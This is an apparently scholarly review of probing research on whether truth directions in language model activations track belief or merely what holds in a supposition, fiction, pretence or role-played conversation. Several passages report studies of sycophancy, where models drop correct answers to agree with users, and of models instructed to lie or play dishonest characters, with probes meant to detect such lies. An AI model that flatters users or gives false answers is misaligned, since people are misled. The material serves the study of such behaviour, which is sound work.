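### A separate mark for the frame

If S is as large as E, the truth direction fails as a belief box, but the model could still distinguish supposing from believing. For example, one direction could mark whether a claim holds in its frame, and a second could mark whether the frame is reality. The values below are invented.

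| Claim and context | Holds in its frame | Frame is reality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Penguins can swim", stated plainly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Penguins can fly", stated plainly | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Penguins can fly", after supposing that they can | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Penguins cannot fly", after supposing that they can | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In the column for what holds in the frame, the supposed claim that penguins can fly gets the same value as the believed claim that they can swim. The sum separates them because only a claim that holds in reality scores above 1. But the sum still doesn't quite track what the model believes, because "Penguins can swim" would score 0 if it came up while the model was supposing that penguins can fly, even though the model believed it throughout.

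Standard training would not detect how the model marks the frame. When every training sentence is a plain statement about the real world, the frame has the same value in all of them, so it cancels out of the difference between the true and false averages. A remedy similar to the one for negation would be to train on true and false claims in several frames, with labels for both truth and frame.

Models may track endorsement separately from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that a probe separating what people in a historical era believed from what they considered false was nearly at right angles to the truth probe.

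The second direction would have to affect how the model uses a claim. Finding the direction with a probe wouldn't be enough, because the probe might distinguish suppositions from plain statements just by detecting the word "suppose". If a researcher moved a supposed claim along the direction towards "reality", the model should treat the claim as a fact, for instance by still relying on it after the prompt has ended the supposition.

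A model might also distinguish believing from supposing without any such direction. Self-attention gives it access to earlier tokens, so it could check for the word "suppose" whenever the difference mattered, without marking each claim in advance. A probe at the end of the sentence would then miss the distinction, even though the model's behaviour would reflect it.

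## Facts inside fiction and instructions to pretend

Language models learn from text that contains many claims that are true only in a story, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A researcher can score such a claim without asking the model to suppose anything. Ying and colleagues found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes trained on ordinary facts scored fictional truths higher than fictional falsehoods, much as they do with facts about geography. If a truth direction marked what the model believes about the real world, one might expect the claim about Frodo to score low.

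### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues compared five kinds of true and false claims.

| Kind | Counts as true | Counts as false |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
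| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

Another language model drafted about 1,200 claims for each of the first four kinds, half of them true, and the researchers removed the poor ones by hand. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing collection. The main model was the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. Outside the ethical set, each claim appeared as the model's own reply to the request "Please tell me a fact." The logistic probes read the average activation over the whole reply at layer 33 of 80.

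Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on, and all five transferred well to the other kinds. The probe for definitions, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

The directions themselves nevertheless looked unrelated, since most pairs were almost at right angles. The activations have 8,192 components but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so most of a probe's weights hardly affect its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore used a different measure of similarity:

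similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test set's activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test statements. This correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary angle accounted for 56%. A right angle between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they mark different things. This also applies to the nearly perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found when they changed the wording of a prompt.

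### Agreeing with experts, and pretending to be dishonest

The probes failed on two other datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One of them tests sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model answered multiple-choice science questions, then answered them again after a user claimed to be an expert and suggested an answer. When the model abandoned its first answer for the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time, Ying and colleagues counted the new answer as a lie.

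Calling it a lie assumes that the model still believed its first answer. But the user might be a Stanford professor giving an opinion about physics, which is evidence, and a model that took it into account could be revising its belief. The model gave way more often when it had been less confident and when its first answer had been wrong, as we would expect if it was treating the user's opinion as evidence. If it did change its belief, there was no lie for a truth probe to detect. Chat training does seem to matter, though, since probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on this dataset in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

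The other dataset is closer to pretence. The prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and the model's reply is a true or a false statement. (A later section covers a similar instruction, to talk as if it were opposite day.) The researchers reversed the labels, counting a *true* statement as the lie because the user expects falsehoods. A probe that still scored true statements above false ones would get an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked what the prompt called for would get an AUROC near 1. Subtracting each reported figure from 1 gives the probe's AUROC for ordinary truth.

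| Probe trained on | Tested on | Reported AUROC | AUROC for ordinary truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | Pretend statements | about 0.55 | about 0.45 |
| Pretend statements | Ordinary statements | about 0.28 | about 0.72 |

The first row is evidence against the idea that these probes detect belief. Someone who plays a dishonest character still knows which of the character's statements are true, so a probe that detects belief should have separated the true statements from the false ones. The result doesn't fit the answer reading from the previous section either, since that predicts an AUROC near 1. An AUROC near 0.5 could also arise if the prompt reversed the ranking for some statements and left it unchanged for others.

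The second row is more encouraging. The probe trained under the pretence learned to score false statements above true ones, and it tended to do the same with ordinary statements. Reversing its scores would therefore separate ordinary truths from falsehoods moderately well. So some information about what is actually true remains when the model is told to pretend, although the probes trained on ordinary statements mostly fail to detect it.

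When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on each of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes had failed to find it. Because of the reversed labels, "truth" is a slightly misleading name for what this probe found. It has to rank "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in Spain" in an ordinary reply, and below it when the model is pretending to be dishonest. The probe is a weighted sum that gives each feature the same weight in every context, so it can't produce this reversal from one feature for real truth and another for whether the model is pretending. The activations must contain something that reverses with the prompt, such as whether the statement is what the user asked for. A probe that tracks this could help to catch lies, but a belief box shouldn't reverse when the model pretends.

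### Removing directions from the activations

The same team also removed directions to see which kinds of truth depend on them. If v is a direction of length 1, replacing an activation h with

h − (h·v)v

leaves every sentence with a score of 0 along v. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction in this way, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first shared direction classified between 85% and 100% of the statements in each dataset correctly, and the next few also worked across the board. Once these were gone, they could still find directions that separated true from false for one kind of claim and did little better than guessing on the rest.

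In a second experiment, the researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognize one kind of truth, then retrained the probes. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own material, but they now transferred to some kinds and not others, depending on which kind had been erased. The model seems to have many overlapping truth directions, which are the "spectrum" in the paper's title. Some are shared by all five kinds of truth, some by a few, and some are specific to one.

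Probably none of these directions distinguishes fact from fiction. Half the claims of every kind, including fictional ones, are labeled true and half false, so a probe cannot predict a claim's label from whether it comes from a story.

### Steering with general and specific directions

Among all these directions, the shared one looks most like a belief box, because it covers every subject. To find out whether the model uses it, Ying and colleagues turned to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and calculated

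ln P(correct answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

before and after they added a direction to the output of layer 15. Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the specific directions made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and the general direction made it about 7% less likely. Both effects were larger, at around 0.10, on the questions where the model had been most confident of the right answer.

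The general direction thus did badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use a representation in a way suitable for belief. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific directions, and that only those affect the output. They also point out that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm.

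These effects are small, though, and come from one model and one steering strength. The researchers also added the same vector whichever answer came next, so it gave the model no information about which answer was true. If a direction did mark belief, adding it might make the model more likely to accept whatever answer it was considering. The general direction did make both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. Marks and Tegmark got much larger effects when they steered a model as it processed a particular false claim and then asked it whether the claim was true. A better test of whether a model uses a direction would raise one claim's score along it and check whether the model starts to draw conclusions from that claim.

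### What "Frodo carried the Ring" says

A reader of Tolkien imagines that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor. She also believes that *in the story* he carried it there, and she would bet on it in a quiz. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed that statements about fiction often contain the operator "in such-and-such fiction", whether or not speakers say it aloud. On his analysis, a claim is true in a fiction if, among the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, it is true in those most like ours.

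The high score for Frodo therefore has two possible explanations. The score may ignore the fictional frame and treat sentences from a story the same as sentences from an atlas. Or the model may treat the sentence as shorthand for a claim about the novel, which is true and which the model could well believe. In the second case, the score would be behaving exactly as a belief box should.

The experiment makes the second explanation plausible. Someone who asks for a fact and hears "Peter Pan can fly" will take the reply to be about the story, because the name makes that obvious. As claims about the real world, the two sentences about Captain America's name are both untrue, and "Peter Pan cannot fly" is arguably correct. A probe for literal truth would therefore have done poorly on such pairs.

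Some philosophers deny that "Sherlock Holmes is a detective" is short for "In the stories, Sherlock Holmes is a detective." They think a person who says the shorter sentence is taking part in a game of make-believe. If a model's sentences about Frodo work the same way, a high score along the truth direction looks more like a sign of pretence than of belief.

A more mundane possibility follows from the toy network of Ravfogel and colleagues, which compares the attribute it has stored for a subject with the one in the text. This comparison would work as well for Frodo and Mordor as for France and Paris, and it doesn't use the frame.

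Stating the frame would help to decide.

| Statement | If the score ignores the frame | If the model fills in "in the story" |
|---|---|---|
| Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor | High | High |
| In the novel, Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor | High | High |
| In real life, Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor | High | Low |
| In real life, Paris is in France | High | High |

The last row tests whether the words "in real life" lower every score, as they might if people mostly use them to correct mistakes. The researcher should also compare scores across kinds. AUROC measures only whether fictional truths score higher than fictional falsehoods, so it would still be 1 if all the truths scored −3 and all the falsehoods −5, even if an ordinary falsehood like "Paris is in Spain" scored −2.

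Even a low score in the third row would not distinguish the belief reading from the frame reading, because both allow for a frame stated in the sentence. Distinguishing them requires a claim that the model treats as true only temporarily, such as a supposition it has just been given. Steering could at least show whether the unstated frame matters. A researcher could find the direction that leads from "in the novel" to "in real life", shift the model's representation of the plain sentence about Frodo along it, and see whether the truth score falls.

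Models have information about which things are fictional. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B prompts like "Is Mordor real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The average probability of "real" was 0.002 for 24 famous fictional things, including Mordor, Hogwarts and Darth Vader, and 0.994 for real counterparts such as Patagonia and Eton College. But this information can affect a model's answer to a direct question without affecting the truth score of a sentence about Frodo. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes six ways to read from a model's activations whether a name is real or made up, one of which uses a single neuron, and notes that none of them shows that the signal drives the model's behaviour.

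Earlier researchers put the frame into their questions, but they looked at answers rather than truth scores. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) gave nine models 885 statements, 83 of them fictional, and asked both "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" None of the models, which are now old, was perfectly consistent across wordings. Khatun and Brown wanted the same answer to both questions, but answering "yes" and then "no" would be sensible for a sentence about Frodo.

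*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports a model's answers when asked who lives at 4 Privet Drive "in real life". The model first answered Harry Potter. After the researchers steered it towards truthfulness, it named J.K. Rowling, who is a real person but also the wrong answer. On another question, the steered model still said that Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street in real life. These are single examples from an early model, but they suggest that steering towards truth does not reliably make a model answer about the real world instead of the story.

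### Fiction as neither true nor false

Ying and colleagues decided in advance to count fictional truths as true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) instead labels them "neither", because the study concerned truth about the real world. The distinction matters most in medicine, where nobody should mistake a fictional drug for a real cure.

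The researchers used two sorts of "neither" statement. Fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", are about things a model has probably read about. Synthetic ones, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", use names that a program invented and the researchers checked against databases and web searches. They then tested how a model's verdicts on real truths change if some of the "neither" statements count as true. They measured the retraction rate, which is the share of real truths accepted at first but not afterwards.

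In the behavioural test, the researchers gave each model 100 fictional or synthetic statements, then asked whether a real statement was true, false or neither. They made two synthetic sets, one with letter patterns like those of real names and one with patterns like those of fictional names. The table gives the median retraction rates for 21 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
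|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, patterned on real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, patterned on fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, only those true in their stories | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Familiar fiction was less disruptive than unfamiliar nonsense. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, though they say they cannot fully separate it from related factors. Sutradhar and Roger found something similar when they trained models on documents presenting a false claim as fact. The average probability of "real" rose from 0.008 to 0.343 for invented things, but only from 0.002 to 0.063 for famous fictional ones. Models may be better at separating a story from reality when the story is already familiar.

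The median retraction rate of 0.27 for cities may overstate how poorly the models separated fiction from fact. It looks high because a person would not start to doubt where real towns are after reading 100 sentences about imaginary ones. But the prompt did not label the sentences as fiction, and a model that answered "neither" for a real city may have taken the whole quiz to be about an invented world. The rate counts "neither" as a retraction, just like "false".

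The probing test gave much lower rates, below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicine and 0.08 for words. For this test, Dies and colleagues only relabelled the "neither" statements as true and retrained the probe on activations from the same sentences. The low rates mean that a probe can group fiction with real truths and still recognize nearly all of the real truths. They don't show that the models' inner beliefs were steadier than their answers, because the models' input did not change. They also don't show how cleanly either probe sorts the fictional statements, because they cover only real truths. But they suggest that the choice of labels partly determines whether a "truth direction" includes fictional statements.

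A follow-up looks at how beliefs support one another. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a believed claim P as

γ(P) = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x)

where x ranges over the other claims that the model does not disbelieve and t is a threshold for belief. They estimate Pr(P | x) by probing sentences of the form "Given x, P". Average stability was highest for city locations, with a median of 0.88 across 12 models, against 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for definitions. When they compared beliefs that the models held with equal confidence, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenges in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This is evidence that a probe can detect something about how firmly a model holds a claim, beyond the probability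 it gives that claim alone. The sentences also resemble suppositions, since "given x" asks the model to take x for granted. But x is never a claim that the model rejects, so the method does not show what happens to the truth score when a model has to reason from a premise it takes to be false.

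## Claims judged under a premise

The direct test is to place a premise before a claim, affirm or deny the premise, and read the claim's truth score. Schouten and colleagues have done this in the most detail, though with models that are now old. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which date from 2023, and OLMo 7B with and without training to follow instructions.

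In one kind of prompt, the model reads that it is looking at a picture. The premise is that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description of the picture, and the claim is that "The children are wet" is correct. The other kind starts with a school science question, such as why fog reduces visibility. The premises are relevant facts, such as "Fog is made of water droplets", and the claim is that a certain answer is correct.

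Schouten and colleagues tested each claim after a premise labeled correct in the prompt, after the same premise labeled incorrect, after an unrelated premise, after random letters, and with no premise. Each prompt ended in "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe read the activation at that word. They ran every claim with both endings and combined the results into one probability.

They found directions in four ways: the difference of averages, logistic regression, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, and their own variant of that method. The table gives average probabilities for Llama 2 7B from a difference-of-averages probe trained on claims without premises.

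| Premise | Science answer that follows | Science answer it rules out | Picture claim that follows | Picture claim it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Called incorrect | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| None (all claims) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Premises described as correct moved the probe's scores in the right direction, even though the probe was trained without any. Bao and colleagues likewise found that probes trained on plain facts generalize to answers based on a supplied passage. The belief reading and the frame reading both explain this. A model that believed the caption because it trusted the prompt would conclude that the children are wet, and so would a model that only took the caption as given.

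The denied science premises are more informative, because they are true and the model may well believe them. If the model relied on its own opinion of the premise, the score would stay at 0.71 after the denial. If it relied on the prompt, the score would fall to 0.49 or below. The score fell most of the way, to 0.54. A person told without explanation that fog isn't made of water droplets probably wouldn't change her mind, but she could suppose it for an exercise. So the result looks more like supposing than believing, unless the model believes prompts far more readily than people believe strangers. In its later layers, the instruction-trained OLMo relied on the prompt more than the base version did.

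Denying the premise had no effect when the premise was a picture caption. "The children are wet" scored as high when the prompt called the caption about children in water incorrect as when it called the caption correct. The larger Llama model gave similar scores, 0.58 after an affirmed caption and 0.56 after a denied one. These results are hard to describe as inference from a premise, whether believed or supposed. The probe may just be responding to the mention of children and water, which fits the earlier worry that truth probes detect likely text.

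### Measuring the errors

Schouten and colleagues define the premise effect as the claim's probability after the affirmed premise minus its probability with no premise. One score counts premise effects in the wrong direction, and four others express different errors as multiples of the premise effect. The values below are for the same probe as before.

| Score | What it measures, divided by the premise effect | Science | Pictures |
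|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Change caused by random letters | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| E2 | Change caused by an unrelated premise | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| E3 | Support that a denied premise still gives | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| E4 | Difference between affirming and denying the premise | 1.28 | 0.67 |

E3 and E4 can't both be zero. A model that accepts the premise as the prompt presents it should have an E3 of 0, and one that relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true should have an E4 of 0. For science answers that follow from their premises, the average premise effect is 0.71 − 0.49 = 0.22. These averages give an E3 of 0.05/0.22 ≈ 0.23 and an E4 of 0.17/0.22 ≈ 0.77. The values in the table differ because Schouten and colleagues calculated the scores for each claim before averaging them.

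E1 and E2 should both be near zero, but both were much higher. Random letters moved the science scores about two thirds as far as a real premise did, and just as far with a logistic probe. E1 and E2 ignore the direction of the change, so random variation counts against the probe. A claim with a tiny premise effect can also produce a huge ratio, though Schouten and colleagues trimmed the extremes. Training the probe on claims with affirmed premises reduced E1 to 0.51 and E2 to 0.61 for science, which is still high for text that has no bearing on the answer. Similarly, Ravfogel and colleagues found that false sentences made a correct answer about something else less likely.

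Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe performed better than chance and also ignored the premises. Their results therefore give no evidence that any layer holds the model's assessment of a claim before the premise affects it.

### Moving the premise along the direction

In the second experiment, Schouten and colleagues edited activations in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. They shifted the activations of an affirmed science premise towards "false" by the full distance between the average true and false statements, then read the claim along the same direction. Claims that followed from the premise became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and claims that the premise ruled out became more probable.

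This is better evidence than a correlation because the position of one statement along the direction partly determines the position of another, depending on how the two are logically related. It may not follow that the model believed the premise less and therefore believed the claim less.

Nichols and Stich's theory predicts the same result if the model believes neither. On the single-code hypothesis, the same inference processes work on beliefs and suppositions, so changing a supposition changes what follows from it. If the child at the tea party decides that the pretend cups hold sand instead of tea, she will draw different conclusions about the upturned cup, though she never believed the cups held either. The experiment therefore shows that the direction plays a part in inference, as it should whether it marks belief or what holds in the frame.

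The edit changed the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, so it may instead have only weakened the prompt's endorsement of the premise, without changing what the model represents as true about fog.

### False premises in newer models

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families on arguments with true and false conclusions. In one argument, all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. The conclusion is false but follows from the premises. Qwen2.5 32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of valid arguments with a false conclusion. The 61% rose to 93% when the model could reason in writing before answering.

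They then compared two directions, one separating "valid" from "invalid" verdicts on arguments and one separating "true" from "false" verdicts on the conclusions alone. In the two models they describe most fully, the cosine similarity between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For unrelated directions, such as one for harmless requests, it was −0.17 to 0.13. Steering along the truth direction could also flip verdicts about validity, and vice versa.

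So following from the premises and being true in the world partly share a direction, as the frame reading would suggest. But the activations came from the last token before the verdict, and steering worked only in late layers. The shared part could instead reflect an affirmative answer the model is about to give, whether "valid" or "true".

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studied models' behaviour and found that they could not reliably set aside a stored fact, such as that Paris is in France, to answer a counterfactual question.

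A contrary premise may also rotate the truth direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, computed a direction for each statement with and without background text, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle ones. They were further apart when the text contradicted what the model had stored than when it agreed. Angles can exaggerate such differences, as with the five kinds of truth, but a fixed probe could still lose accuracy after premises that contradict what the model has stored, which matter most here.

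It might be worth measuring a direction for how possible an event is alongside the truth direction. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found directions that separate probable events (chilling a drink with ice) from improbable ones (chilling it with snow) and impossible ones (chilling it with fire). The study used no premises. If a prompt supposed that fire cools drinks and the event still registered as impossible, the model would still be representing what is possible in reality during the supposition.

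### Supposing, hearing and mentioning

None of these experiments clearly contrasts "suppose that p" with "a reliable source reports that p". Schouten and colleagues' prompts include a flat statement that the premises are correct, which a model could treat as a supposition or as a reliable report.

Studies of models' answers suggest that the wording of a premise could matter. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, introduced the same new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and asked models how probable a related claim now was. The first wording moved the probability 2 to 9 percentage points further in 13 of 15 model set-ups. The study did not test a version with "suppose".

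Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told four frontier models how accurate a source had been in the past. The models adopted its wrong answers more often as the stated accuracy rose. But when a credible source made a suggestion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 98% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 27%. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters almost always identified the source with the better record, yet swapping the records changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. So if a truth score doesn't rise after a reliable report, the model may have ignored the source.

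Mentioning an answer can affect a model's response more than how the speaker uses that answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B had repeated when asked again. Asking once more corrected two of them and asking in a fresh chat corrected none, but a message containing the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. A supposition also mentions its claim, so a test of supposition needs a prompt that mentions the claim without supposing it.

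Schouten and colleagues also did not check whether a premise stops having an effect once the prompt withdraws it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, which again looked only at answers. In its simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if none has it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both, so B is still the right choice after the prompt withdraws its priority. Ten open-weight models all chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right only 46.7% of the time in cases like this, where the answer should stay the same, against 93.1% where it should change. They often treated the loss of one reason as a reason against the conclusion. A test therefore has to show whether a model treats a withdrawn premise as a denied one.

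### A prompt set for both comparisons

The claim that Lake Balaton is more than 15 metres deep is false, since the deepest point is about 12 metres, but a small model might have low confidence either way. Suppose the claim scores −1 when the prompt only gives it as a sentence to translate, and that the score works like the log-odds described earlier. A survey result that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should then add ln 20, or about 3, to the score. In the table, X stands for the claim, and the scores are invented to show the pattern each reading predicts.

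| Opening | Later text | If the score marks belief | If it marks what holds in the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate this sentence: "X" | None | −1 | −1 |
| Whatever the water authority's survey found, suppose that X | None | −1 | 4 |
| Whatever the water authority's survey found, suppose that X | Now drop anything assumed for the sake of argument | −1 | −1 |
| Whatever the water authority's survey found, suppose that X | The survey was a hoax | −1 | 4 |
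| The water authority's survey found that X | None | 2 | 2 |
| The water authority's survey found that X | Now drop anything assumed for the sake of argument | 2 | 2 |
| The water authority's survey found that X | The survey was a hoax | −1 | −1 |

Every prompt ends with a fresh copy of the bare sentence, and the researcher reads the score there. If the score depended only on what the prompt mentioned, it would be about the same in all seven rows. If the model takes account of sources, an anonymous comment should raise the score much less than the survey does.

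For a score that does rise during the supposition, the effect that survives withdrawal is

remaining effect = (score after withdrawal − translation score) / (score during supposition − translation score)

A value of 0 means the supposition has ended, as quarantine requires. A value of 1 means it is still fully in force, and a negative value suggests that the model treated the withdrawal as a denial. A second claim, that the lake is more than 10 metres deep, helps detect that mistake. It follows from the supposition but is also true, so withdrawing the supposition shouldn't lower its score below its starting value.

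As with the penguins, the researcher also needs to check, in separate runs, that the evidence changes the model's answers about the real lake. Finally, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" should appear after every opening. If the probe's scores no longer separate these two sentences, the premise has disrupted the probe, and its score for the lake is uninformative.

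## Opposite day, role-played conversations and science-fiction stories

A check like the one with Paris also works when the context is a whole conversation instead of a single premise. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) scored general science questions alongside questions about the conversation's topic. They found that a truth direction can reverse on questions about the topic while still working on the science questions.

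### Scoring both answers

Their main model was the instruction-trained, 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They wrote two kinds of yes/no question. The general questions had answers that no conversation should change, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and "Are you a large language model?" The topic questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). "Yes" was the right answer to half the questions, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "yes".

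The researchers put each question at the end of the conversation twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. Because they supplied both answers, the probe was not reading an answer the model was about to give. It could still have been detecting whether the supplied answer matched the one the model would have chosen.

A logistic probe trained on 90% of the general questions gives each answer a score φ. For one question, the margin is

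margin = φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)

and Lampinen and colleagues add up the margins over a set of questions. "Right" always means right according to the ordinary facts. Suppose that "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, which gives a margin of 5. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the margin is still 5. It becomes −5 only if the two answers swap places, so a negative margin can't come from a shift that affects every answer equally.

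### Opposite day

In the simplest prompt, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In its scripted replies, the model plays along by saying that today is *not* opposite day and that it will *not* give opposite answers. It then gives two examples, saying that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

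After the announcement, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones much less cleanly, and after the examples it ranked the wrong answers higher. The model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, which means it mostly did as the user asked. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way, and the reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

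The answer reading predicts this reversal when a model is told to answer falsely, whereas a mark of belief shouldn't reverse during a game. The instruction to pretend to be dishonest had a weaker effect on Ying and colleagues' probes, leaving them close to chance, perhaps because their prompt contained no examples.

Lampinen and colleagues then retrained the probe with opposite-day versions of the general questions in the training data, labelled according to the real facts. The new probe had to use a feature that stays the same when an instruction reverses the answers. They used the new probe's more robust direction in the rest of the experiments.

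### Instructions to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models for a verdict of "True" or "False" on each of many statements. One prompt described the model as honest and asked for a correct assessment, another just asked for an assessment, and a third described the model as dishonest and asked for an incorrect one. The table gives the percentage of plain affirmative statements on which the verdict matched the facts.

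| Model | Neutral prompt | Truthful prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 97.1 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1 | 97.9 | 15.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96.1 | 95.0 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94.0 | 93.6 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.2 | 99.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6 | 97.1 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.0 | 96.1 | 92.2 |

Long and colleagues write that all the models readily reversed their answers, but only the first two clearly did, and Mistral's answers hardly changed. They analysed the activations of those two models.

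Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each prompt and layer to predict the verdict the prompt called for, using the activation just before the model answers. At layer 16 of Llama, probes built with Bürger's method were 83% accurate under the truthful prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one. The researchers conclude that the model keeps its information about the facts and swaps the answer in later layers.

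They may be right, but these probes can't show it. Under the deceptive prompt, the required verdict is always the opposite of the truth, as it was for the rivals in Jayabahu's game. Each prompt also had its own probe, which could point whichever way fit its labels. To find out whether the truth direction reverses, a researcher has to train a probe on ordinary prompts and apply it unchanged to deceptive ones, as Lampinen and colleagues did with opposite day.

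Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (128,000 features per layer for Llama). They averaged these features over a set of statements and compared the averages under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. The truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the truthful and neutral averages kept a cosine similarity above 0.95. Some features were active almost exclusively under one kind of instruction.

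Each average combines true and false statements, so comparing the averages provides little evidence about the truth direction. The comparison is more relevant to the idea of a separate mark for the frame, since a feature that is active only when the model has to lie could help it keep track of how to use the information it has. But the features may just be responding to words in the prompts like "dishonest" and "deceptive". Long and colleagues did not test whether changing the features changes the answers.

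### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues took their first long conversation from Shanahan and Singler's *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), in which the pair coaxed a language model into discussing its supposed consciousness. In the second, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, the body's energy centres in some Indian traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation. The researchers changed the model's name where necessary and gave Gemma the scripts as though it had written the model's replies.

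By the end of each conversation, the sturdier direction scored wrong answers to topic questions higher than right ones. The margin between right and wrong answers to general questions stayed roughly the same. The table shows how accurately Gemma itself answered.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
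| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, "accurate" means denying that the model has experiences, and that denial is open to dispute. This is partly why the researchers added the chakras conversation, where the right answers are clearer. The drop to 63.3% on identity questions is notable because Lampinen and colleagues class these as general questions. A character who claims to be a god might well give odd answers about being a language model.

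The reversal probably doesn't mean that the conversations broke the probe, because a broken probe should produce margins near zero on questions about science as well as chakras. Conversations can make truth probes less accurate, however. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that they work quite well on short conversations that end with a lie, but less well when the lie comes earlier. Lampinen and colleagues also chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled general questions in these same conversations, which favours a stable result on those questions. But the reversal on topic questions appeared about as soon as any layer could separate true from false, and it persisted in later layers.

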